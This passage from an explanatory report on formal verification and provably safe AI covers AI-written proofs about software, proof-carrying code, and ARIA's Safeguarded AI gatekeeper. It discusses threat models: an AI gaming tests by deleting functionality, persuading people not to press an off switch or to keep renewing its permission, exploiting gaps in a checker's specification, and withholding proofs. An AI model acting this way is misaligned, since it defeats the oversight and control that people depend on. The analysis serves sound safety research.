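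The specification deliberately leaves the order open so that the server can work faster by returning messages in the order they are stored on disk. But this also allows the server to read the boss's inbox first, then put the newest message at the top if the boss is planning layoffs and the oldest at the top otherwise. Either order meets the specification, so the server could be proved correct despite leaking the boss's plans. Twenty messages can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, enough for a single list to reveal any password of 12 lower-case letters.

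*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2006) discusses the general form of this problem, known as the Refinement Paradox. Suppose a specification lets a program set a visible variable to any value. Programmers may normally choose any value the specification allows, so a program that copies a secret into the variable meets the specification, even though it reveals the whole secret and the specification reveals none of it.

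Morgan's solution is to track every value the secret could still have, as far as an observer can tell, and to reject a program that rules out more of these values than its specification does. Suppose the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the program displays 0 if the secret is even and 1 if it is odd. An observer who sees 0 knows the secret is 0 or 2. Erasing the display afterwards makes no difference, because the observer has already seen it.

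The obvious repair for the email server is to require a fixed order, such as newest first. The employee then gets the same list whatever is in the boss's inbox, but its arrival time may still depend on that inbox. For example, if the server searches one file containing everyone's mail, the employee's list could arrive later on a day when the boss receives a lot of mail.

The designers could then require the answer to always take the same total time, but the server might still write to memory at different moments depending on the boss's mail. A spy who has rented space on the same cloud computer may be able to detect the difference. Such indirect leaks are called side channels, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited them in real processors.

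Each repair adds something that the previous specification left out. The designers of an email server can learn what to add from decades of attacks on similar software, but the designers of a superintelligent AI have no such history to learn from.

#### A menu of fixed behaviours

Specifying every detail of a program would close these leaks, but it would also prevent anyone from making the program faster. Chlipala proposes a compromise in which the specification lists several behaviours, each fully determined and safe, and the system picks one. For the email server, the list might include "newest first", "oldest first" and "alphabetical by sender", which all depend only on the employee's own messages.

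The system must choose without using the secret. If the server picked "newest first" when the boss was planning layoffs and "oldest first" otherwise, the choice would leak the secret again.

Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, turned this idea into a definition that a proof assistant can use. Suppose a program reads a username u, which it may leak, and a passphrase s, which it may not. Let k be a record of everything an eavesdropper might learn from the program's activity. It includes the memory addresses the program uses and which way it goes at each yes-or-no decision, but not the values it stores. The requirement is:

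*There is a function f such that, for every u and every s, k = f(u).*

One function has to work for every passphrase, so k can't depend on the passphrase. The order of the words is essential, because a program could leak everything if the requirement were "for every s, there is a function f such that k = f(u) for every u". f could then be a different function for each passphrase, and for the passphrase "rosebud" it could be the function that always returns "rosebud".

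Conoly and colleagues proved that several cryptographic routines meet requirements of this kind, down to the machine code their compiler produces. The compiler can still determine details such as where in memory to put temporary data, but those details can't depend on secrets. The proofs don't cover the processor, so they assume that it leaks nothing beyond what is in k.

Chlipala suggests that the same pattern could help with AI. The behaviours on the menu might all respect human rights but lead to very different factory designs. The AI "gets to surprise us exactly once", when it chooses, and after that its behaviour stays within limits that people have already judged safe.

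This would prevent an AI from exploiting the freedom in a loose specification. But someone has to prove that every permitted behaviour respects human rights, which requires the missing definition. The method is most useful when people can already recognise a safe behaviour and want to allow different ways of achieving it.

### Proving less

Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with requirements that people can already state, before attempting one like "don't drive humanity extinct". Many of these requirements apply to almost any program, so people could write them once and reuse them.

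Memory safety, one of the clearest safety properties, means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is entitled to use. The bug that testers found in Lean's runtime broke this rule, and attackers often use similar bugs to take over computers. A proof of memory safety would remove this class of attacks, including any that an AI might use to break out of the program that contains it. It would not stop an AI from asking an employee for a password or explaining how to make a virus.

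Confidentiality is harder to state, as the email server shows, but proofs of it could help protect medical records, cryptographic keys and the weights of powerful AI models. Some programs have to reveal a little, so the specification must define exactly how much. A login page, for example, has to tell a visitor whether a password is correct. The proof also covers only the channels included in the formal model, and an employee with legitimate access can still copy the secret.

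Hatfield-Dodds welcomed better software security but did not think it was really an AI safety agenda. Another commenter replied that a lab with a well-behaved AI could still lose control of the situation if a hostile government stole a copy. Both can be right, because security protects a dangerous model from theft but does not make it safer for its owners.

For DNA, Omohundro proposed that synthesis machines make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. "Make only sequences on this list" is an exact requirement that does not mention viruses, terrorists or help. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. However, their manifesto describes AI that would make only designs "provably safe for humans", so Dickson had some reason to read their proposal that way.

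A list of approved sequences would stop a rogue AI from ordering smallpox from a machine that enforced the list. It would also slow legitimate research, because the board would have to approve every new sequence. The board could make a mistake, and an attacker might join several approved fragments into something dangerous or find an older machine without the restriction.

An off switch sounds even simpler. Engineers could require that a computer lose power within one second of someone pressing a button, and a circuit with a few parts could do this however complicated the AI was. The switch would let people stop a malfunctioning AI on that computer, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere or undo anything the AI had already done.

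The AI might also persuade people not to press the button. A rule against interfering with their decision would have the same problem as the rule about terrorists, because "interfere" is as hard to define as "help". Designers could instead make the computer turn itself off every hour unless someone renews its permission to run. Then nobody would have to press a button in an emergency, but the AI could still persuade people to keep renewing.

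## If AI writes the proofs, does the program still need to be small?

Proofs used to take so much work that hardly anyone wrote one for a large program. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years and covered 8,700 lines of C. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to reduce this work so much that formal verification would become a normal part of programming. He considered writing proofs one of the best uses for a language model, because its mistakes do little harm when a checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

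Within a year, AI systems had written more than 180 million lines of proof about widely used software. If they could also write the proofs for an AI's core, the core would no longer have to be small enough for people to prove correct by hand.

### From single steps to whole proofs

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software company Galois, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed many complex proof steps alone but needed a Galois expert to manage the project.

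In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues tested "vericoding", their term for having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. Off-the-shelf language models solved 82% of the problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, and Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean users must supply more of the steps. By 2026, GPT-5.4 could solve 95% of 423 Lean problems from this benchmark when it could search Lean's mathematical library and had up to 50 calls per problem.

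Repeated attempts also worked well in Coq. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general-purpose programming agent writes a complete proof and submits it to the checker. If the checker rejects it, the agent receives the step that failed and the statement it still has to prove, and can try again up to thirty times. The agent proved everything the researchers gave it, including a library on which earlier AI provers had completed barely one proof in eight.

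If each attempt at a proof has an independent 20% chance of success, thirty attempts will produce at least one valid proof about 99.9% of the time. An AI whose attempts usually fail can therefore be a reliable source of proofs, as long as the checker never accepts an invalid one.

### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, tried having AI write proofs about software that other people had written without proofs in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers included Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier looked for short proofs about small transformers.

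These libraries had no formal specifications, but they did have fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for open-source software. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method turns a fuzz test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. It also adds checks that make the program crash after a memory error, so that such errors can't go unnoticed.
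2. Software combines this program with mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux. It then generates the theorem that the program always finishes without crashing, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, as Coq is now called, checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software generates a new theorem about the repaired version, and Claude proves that instead.

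In the last step, the AI could cheat by removing functionality, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The system therefore penalises repairs, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and records every repair for people to audit.

Claude produced proofs for 239 fuzz tests in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq.

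The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Random tests are unlikely to find these.

Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. For example, a test might compress data, decompress it, and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that this test never fails also shows that the library restores the data correctly.

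OpenNET describes two more ambitious results from the same project. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. That proof couldn't show that the description matched the Python people use, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences in the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

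The no-crash theorems assume that each program runs as a single thread, has a fixed 64 megabytes of memory, and loads no outside code while running. They don't cover faulty hardware or other types of processor. Anyone can raise the memory limit, but the AI then has to repeat the proof. The method doesn't yet work on every program. Anthropic also published specifications for some programs that it had been unable to prove met them.

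### A correct proof about a faulty library

Lim and colleagues built an example in which the no-crash theorem is true but the library has a serious bug. The library lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces, and close it. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once, taking up to 64 bytes, and closes it.

Suppose another program opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes, and then requests 40 more, although only 24 remain. The library should reduce the request to 24. Instead, it compares the request with the full length of 64, allows it, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream, which could be part of someone's password.

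The fuzz test reads only once, so it never triggers this bug. Claude could correctly prove that no input crashes the test.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with what they call verification harnesses. A harness treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and carries out any sequence the library's rules allow. A proof about the harness then covers every program that uses the library properly.

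Someone has to state those rules correctly. If the harness allowed a program to read from a stream it had closed, the program might crash even though the library was not at fault. But if the harness allowed only one read, it would miss the bug. Lim and colleagues had AI agents work out the rules from each library's code and documentation, then checked the results by hand. They published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others, because the proofs must cover arbitrarily long sequences and are harder than those for ordinary fuzz tests.

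Even such a proof would miss any bug that doesn't cause a crash. An online shop might show customers each other's orders without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this a logic bug, where software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. But finding some of them doesn't prove that none remain, and nobody can attempt that proof until someone has stated the rule.

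### Proving more than the absence of crashes

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied AI-written proofs to a much stronger requirement. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the individual machine instructions, in a proof of over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines and adds that it covers a test program for one-to-one conversations, not Signal's whole software library.

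This is better evidence for the safety plan than the no-crash proofs, because the theorem is about what the program is for. But cryptographers had already spent decades working out exactly what a secure message is, and nobody has worked out an equally exact definition of a safe AI.

Both projects verified machine instructions, which removed the compiler from the trusted base, so an attack like Thompson's could not add a hidden password without invalidating the proof. The security company Zellic has extended this approach to x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first published. x86 instructions are harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V instructions, and human experts guided the AI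 models.

The description of the processor is still in the trusted base, and it can be wrong. While verifying xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of RISC-V they were using.

### What a larger program still costs

OpenNET gives 600,000 lines as a typical length for Claude's proof about a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4's original proof had about 23 lines for each line of C. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude wrote far more proof for the same amount of code, even though it proved only that the program never crashes, a much weaker claim than the one proved for seL4.

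The proof is this long partly because a proof about machine code has to deal with details that a programmer never sees, such as which register contains which value. Claude also had little need to keep it short. At the same ratio, a program with 10 million instructions would need about 330 million lines, nearly twice as many as the whole Anthropic and Theorem project produced. AI could write them, but the computing time would still cost money.

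The work of verification could also grow faster than the program, as it does when every operation has to preserve every invariant. Suppose AI cuts the work per check by a factor of a thousand, and the number of checks grows with the square of the program's size. The same total work would then verify a program only about 32 times larger. Dividing the program into separate parts would help much more.

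Size still affects which projects seem worth funding. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment that would still take considerable resources. That limit is more than twenty times the size of seL4, but much smaller than a modern operating system.

A program can also be much easier to verify if its author plans for a proof from the start. In one experiment, an AI agent wrote a simulator in Rocq for all 47 basic RISC-V instructions, proved it correct and converted it to C++. This took less than half an hour and produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq and 2,848 lines of C++. The comparison with Claude's 600,000 lines is rough, because the programs do different things and the simulator's proof excludes the code for input and output. But it suggests a program's design can matter more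 than its length, as it did for seL4 and CompCert.

Theorem is more optimistic about verifying large programs. Its *lf-lean* describes software that takes any program written in Rocq and generates the specification for its Lean translation. People don't have to write a new specification for each program, because the original program determines what the translation must do. Theorem argues that many new features in large programs similarly preserve the behaviour of existing features, so checking could extend to programs of any complexity.

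This method works whenever the old program is the standard the new one has to meet. For example, it could help people replace an AI's core with a faster version. But any fault in the original becomes part of the specification, and someone still has to decide what the first version should do. The method also helps little when an AI's successor is supposed to make different and better decisions.

### Relying on a proof that nobody reads

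People who use a proof checker don't normally need to read the proof. One practitioner writing for the security company zkSecurity shows a short specification for adding two numbers, followed by 20 lines of "cryptic code" whose only purpose is to pass the check by Lean's kernel. After about ten years in program verification, he suspects that the ability to read such code is becoming obsolete.

The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Alpöge's first proof had 17 million lines of Lean, and a later version had 76,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At a thousand lines a day, reading the shorter version would take two and a half months and the longer one about 47 years. Either version is enough to show that the hypothesis is true, but a mathematician who wants to understand why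 it is true has a much better chance with the shorter one.

It also shows that an AI's first proof can be much longer than it has to be. The shorter version is less than 1/200 as long, so some of Claude's 600,000-line proofs might shrink a great deal too. Nobody knows by how much, because a proof about thousands of machine instructions may have to cover many unrelated details.

Mathematicians understood a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Claude wrote its 13-million-line formalization, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) divides into 29,500 intermediate theorems. An AI-written proof about a new program may have no such readable version.

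Engineers sometimes need this kind of understanding for safety. In the water tank example, anyone could see where the proof used the assumption that the sensor was accurate, and lower the threshold to allow for an error. Nobody could do this by reading 600,000 lines. But engineers could state a weaker assumption and have the AI look for a new proof. If it found one, the checker would confirm it. The AI makes up for much of the lost understanding, provided someone thinks of the assumption that might fail. The people at Buncefield needed to ask what would happen if the gauge stuck, and a proof that assumed a working gauge would not have prompted that question.

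### What people still have to read

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things. Finding out what it means in a particular case requires reading the theorem and its assumptions.

An Ethereum Foundation analysis of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, shows why the assumptions matter. SP1 has a setting f, which is 0 when a certain memory feature is off and 1 when it is on. For each step of the program, r is 1 if the step is real, and t is 1 if SP1 has to check the instruction against the original program. SP1 enforces the equation

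(r − t) × (f − 1) = 0.

When f is 0, the second factor is −1, so t must equal r and SP1 has to check every real step. When f is 1, the second factor is 0 and the equation holds whatever t is, so a program could run unchecked instructions. The proofs about SP1 assume that f is 0. They also assume that a certain memory check always succeeds, which the authors couldn't prove directly, according to a comment in the code. A proof checker accepts such assumptions, so people have to notice them and decide whether they are reasonable.

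The theorem proved may also differ from the one people think was proved. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle in less than exponential time. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI proved in Lean was weaker than the one it announced. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the version in its paper, since no mechanical check could do this.

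The problem is greater when an AI writes the mathematical description of a program as well as the proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude describe part of the company's software in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But they point out that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the description, and the AI may have left something out of it. They think the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to describe and what to prove. Lim and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the faulty stream.

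When AI can produce proofs in large numbers, the checker also needs to be more reliable. Suppose a flaw in the checker lets through one bad proof in a million. The checker will almost certainly never accept a bad proof from a mathematician who submits ten proofs in a lifetime, but if an AI submits ten million bad proofs, about ten will pass on average. The risk is higher if the AI has learned to look for such flaws. A small checker that many people have examined is therefore more valuable now than when people wrote every proof.

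Even when a proof is long, people may not have to read much. Reviewers of libshrincs, a C library for digital signatures, can check the main security argument by reading a few hundred lines of definitions and assumptions. A laptop checks the rest in about four minutes.

AI-written proofs make the number of lines in an AI's core much less important than it was for Yudkowsky in 2004. At the rate of seL4's original proof, verifying a core of a million lines would have taken about 2,300 person-years. The results of 2026 suggest that AI may soon be able to prove at least basic properties, such as memory safety, for a program of that size. But these results all concern ordinary software, and none shows whether an AI would keep its goals or what a network's learned weights would make it do.

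Even if AI wrote every proof, a core that did many things would still be hard to judge. If it had 500 functions that affected safety, people would have to read and agree on 500 requirements and consider how they might conflict. A core with five such functions would be much easier to assess, whether its code had a thousand lines or a million.

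## Could a small verified checker guard a large unverified AI?

People can use an AI's proofs without understanding or trusting the AI. Some researchers have therefore given up on keeping the AI simple and require only a simple checker. Their AI could have unverified goals and billions of learned weights, but it could act only after a small trusted program accepted a proof that the action was safe. The Botworld controller, with its untrusted suggester and trusted verifier, was a toy version of this.

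### How proof-carrying code works

George Necula and Peter Lee described proof-carrying code in 1996 as a way to safely run programs from strangers. Felty explains it with a program that adds up a list of numbers. Each item takes up three places in memory, which hold a tag, a number and the address of the next item. A tag of 0 marks the end of the list. The danger is that the program might read memory it isn't allowed to access.

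1. The receiver publishes its safety rules. These include a rule that the program may read only certain memory, such as the places that belong to the list.
2. The producer translates the program into machine code and adds hints. The main hint is an invariant, which is that a certain register holds the address of a valid list each time the loop starts.
3. The producer's software goes through the instructions and builds a logical formula. For every instruction that reads memory, the formula requires that the program be allowed to read that address.
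4. A search program proves the formula, and the producer sends the code, the hints and the proof.
5. The receiver builds the formula again from the code that arrived. The checker then tests whether the proof really proves it.
6. If it does, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes. It has to check the proof only once, but before each run it must confirm that the starting conditions hold, for example that the program has the address of a real list.

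The formula for this program is the claim that the invariant holds when the loop starts, each round preserves it, and the program finishes with a number. The proof therefore covers lists of any length.

Without step 5, a dishonest producer could send a harmful program with a valid proof about a harmless one. The receiver prevents this by building the formula from the code it is about to run. It therefore has to trust the software that builds the formula, as well as the safety rules and the checker.

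In 2002, Felty could rely on automatic proof search because the safety rules were simple and the formulas all had a similar form. AI systems can now prove much more complicated statements, and the receiver's job is still to check the proof.

### Demanding proofs from AI and from hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to advanced AI and to the machines it might use. Computers would not run any program without a proof. An AI could write the program and its proof, but not the proof checker.

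As in Tegmark's 2025 proposal, most of these programs would be ordinary code, not neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that turning everything a network has learned into code might require an AI as capable as a person, and some researchers think that would be too late. But Tegmark and Omohundro would also let an unreadable AI recommend an action if it supplied a proof that the action was safe.

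Proponents of provably safe AI argue that people need to understand only the specification and the checker, which may be a few hundred lines long. It therefore doesn't matter, they say, if nobody can understand a proof about something as complicated as a language model. An AI can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, however intelligent it is, but it might get an invalid proof accepted if the checker had a flaw, as Lean's kernel did in 2026.

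The hardware part of the proposal relies on what Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts. A contract of this kind is a secure device that controls a machine and lets it act only after checking that the action meets a formal rule. In their example of a terrorist group that makes a virus, the group would face a check at every stage:

- The AI that designs molecules would release only designs with a proof of safety.
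- The processors that run AI would accept only certified programs, and factories would not sell processors without this restriction.
- The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of their own.

Several checks are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If the design AI and the synthesiser each miss 10% of dangerous sequences independently, 1% get past both. But if both miss the same 10% because they use the same faulty definition of "dangerous", all of those sequences get through.

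The checks would also have to be everywhere. Tegmark and Omohundro would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build them in, comparing this to the rule that a company must show a drug is safe before selling it. They acknowledge that people can currently run open AI models on any hardware they can get. A law about new chips would not change the chips people already own.

An attacker might also alter the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rarely used instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design would not cover a part that someone added at the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building devices that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, and designing chips that are easier to inspect.

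### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" to a family of approaches that each combine a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) turned this into a plan for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep an AI within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

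His example of a specification compares what happens if the AI acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

*The probability that the AI's actions harm someone who would otherwise have been unharmed is less than 1 in 10,000.*

This comparison means that the AI is not responsible for a heart attack that would have happened anyway. It also means the AI can't make up for harming one person by helping others. Suppose it could prevent a blackout in one district by cutting the power to a street in another, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone on that street. Cutting the power would break the rule even if the blackout was likely to injure hundreds. The designers might want a different rule, but any such rule would still need a formal definition of "harm".

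Dalrymple planned to have AI models of roughly human ability help write the world model, using scientific papers, measurements and conversations with experts. People would review every change. More advanced AI could search for the proofs because the checker would catch any mistakes in them, but no checker can catch a false statement in the world model.

#### Proving the whole AI safe in advance

A gatekeeper could require a proof about the AI before anyone switches it on, but the proof would have to cover everything the network might do, which brings back the problem of unreadable weights. Dalrymple hoped to make the network easier to verify by training it further, partly on cases where the verifier found that it broke the specification.

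A risk score can make such a proof easier, by the same reasoning as the safety score for self-modification. If the score is never negative, is at least 1 whenever harm has occurred, and never rises on average from one step to the next, then a system whose score starts at 0.0001 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever causing harm. Another neural network can generate the score, because the checker only has to confirm that it meets these conditions. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team at the University of Birmingham that works on such scores.

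The proof now has to cover only one step at a time instead of the AI's whole future. It must still cover what the network would do in every state the system might be in. Researchers have done this for small controllers, but not for a leading language model.

#### Checking each action

The alternative is to check each action just before the AI takes it. Dalrymple's plan includes a version of this in which a simple backup controller takes over whenever the AI's action has no proof. Suppose an AI runs the pump of the 100-litre tank. The pump adds up to 5 litres per step, and it now keeps running for one step after a stop command. The backup controller always sends that command.

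- At 88 litres, the AI asks to run the pump. The level could reach 93, and then 98 if the backup took over. The checker accepts the proof.
- At 93 litres, the AI asks to keep the pump running. The level could reach 98, and then 103 if the backup took over. The AI can't prove that this is safe, so the backup takes over immediately and the level stops at 98 or below.

Every action the checker accepts leaves the backup able to prevent an overflow, so the tank is safe whatever the AI outputs. The backup also takes over if a proof doesn't arrive in time. Nobody has to examine the AI's weights, because the proof is about the pump and the tank.

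The proof still depends on an accurate sensor. Dalrymple therefore wanted a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model. At Buncefield, such a monitor with a separate measurement of the flow could have detected that the gauge was not moving while petrol flowed into the tank.

### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA committed £59 million to the programme, which began in mid-2024. Dalrymple wanted it to answer doubts about whether anyone could formally specify safety in the real world, whether an AI with such a guarantee could compete on cost and performance, and whether organisations would choose it over ordinary AI. One group of researchers would develop the mathematical languages and the checker. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to train AI to use them. Other teams would try the results in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical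 trials.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to think the selection would probably end without a winner. Leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway.

ARIA then also dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI that people choose to put behind it. If attackers can use a powerful model without a gatekeeper, their targets need better defences.

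*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new plan from May 2026, moves the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people review them. Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

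In 2026 ARIA awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It also opened a rolling call for more teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of testers attacks each verified system. The attacks could expose false assumptions behind the proofs.

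There is already some evidence that verified components withstand attack. In an American military research programme about a decade ago, professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 held up. Because seL4 controls what other programs can access, it can contain much larger unverified programs.

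In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) describes the goal as proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification". It accepts that attackers would still have other ways in, but expects that closing off software attacks would let defenders concentrate on the remaining ones.

A critic could see the change of direction as a retreat to problems where people already know how to write specifications. The cancelled funding was meant to test whether a gatekeeper could be competitive and useful in the physical world, and the cybersecurity projects can't test that. ARIA responds that AI has made cyberattacks more urgent, and that researchers can learn faster from software than from power grids. Some of the earlier work on physical systems has continued. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and is working with companies on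 tools for the supply chain. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

### What a checker refuses

A checker that requires proof will stop some safe and useful actions. Suppose the tank holds 93 litres and people are about to draw 10. Running the pump would be safe, but if the world model doesn't include this demand, the AI can't prove that it's safe, and the backup takes over.

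These refusals can add up. If the AI has a 95% chance of finding a proof in time for each step of a 20-step plan, it has only a 36% chance of carrying out the whole plan as intended. A better proof searcher would raise that figure, but no searcher can prove an action safe if the world model is too vague to imply that the action is safe. The "no finite rulebook" theorem also means that a checker meant for every possible program would have to refuse some safe ones.

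Nobody has measured how much value a gatekeeper would give up overall. Based on a simplified model of rivals' choices, Dalrymple thought they might agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if the arrangement lasted less than 15 years and still provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. That 5% is a target for the whole arrangement, and it allows a loss of almost 95%. A company whose competitors had not joined the agreement would have a strong reason to leave it.

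Dalrymple's answer was to start where people don't yet trust AI enough to use it. If a grid operator would otherwise use no AI, even a gatekeeper that refuses half of an AI's suggestions could be an improvement. He also restricted the early trials to problems that scientists understand and can measure, where the difficulty comes mostly from the number of parts involved.

Refusing an AI's action is also safe only if the backup is safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop as a pump can, so it needs a backup that can land it. An AI with bad goals could also stop supplying proofs and leave a power grid running on its backup for weeks, so the designers would need a backup that people could live with for that long.

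### A verified checker compared with a verified core

A verified core was supposed to have the right goals and keep them, whereas a checker only limits what the AI can do, whatever its goals. A checker that examines individual actions doesn't need to interpret the AI's weights. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle for those actions, because the AI never has to justify its own logic. The obstacle can return if an action creates another AI that the checker doesn't control.

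The checker depends on a world model even more than the core did. Yudkowsky's proof was meant to cover only what happens inside the computer. A checker that prevents physical harm needs a proof about the outside world, so Dickson's doubts about modelling biology fully apply. Checking is easier when the specification is about software, such as a rule that an AI agent can't read certain files.

A checker's specification doesn't have to list everything people value, but it has to withstand an AI that may be looking for gaps in it. Suppose 100,000 plans satisfy the specification, and three of them would cause a disaster that its writers overlooked. An AI that picked a plan at random would have a 0.003% chance of choosing a disastrous one, but an AI that wanted a disaster could examine all 100,000, choose one of the three, and provide a valid proof that it satisfies the specification. A core that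 had the right goals would try to avoid all three, even though the specification allowed them.

Ammann accepts that as AI takes over proving, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. AI will also help write the specifications and world models, and a proof checker can't detect whether the AI has left something out on purpose. Ammann therefore still lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".
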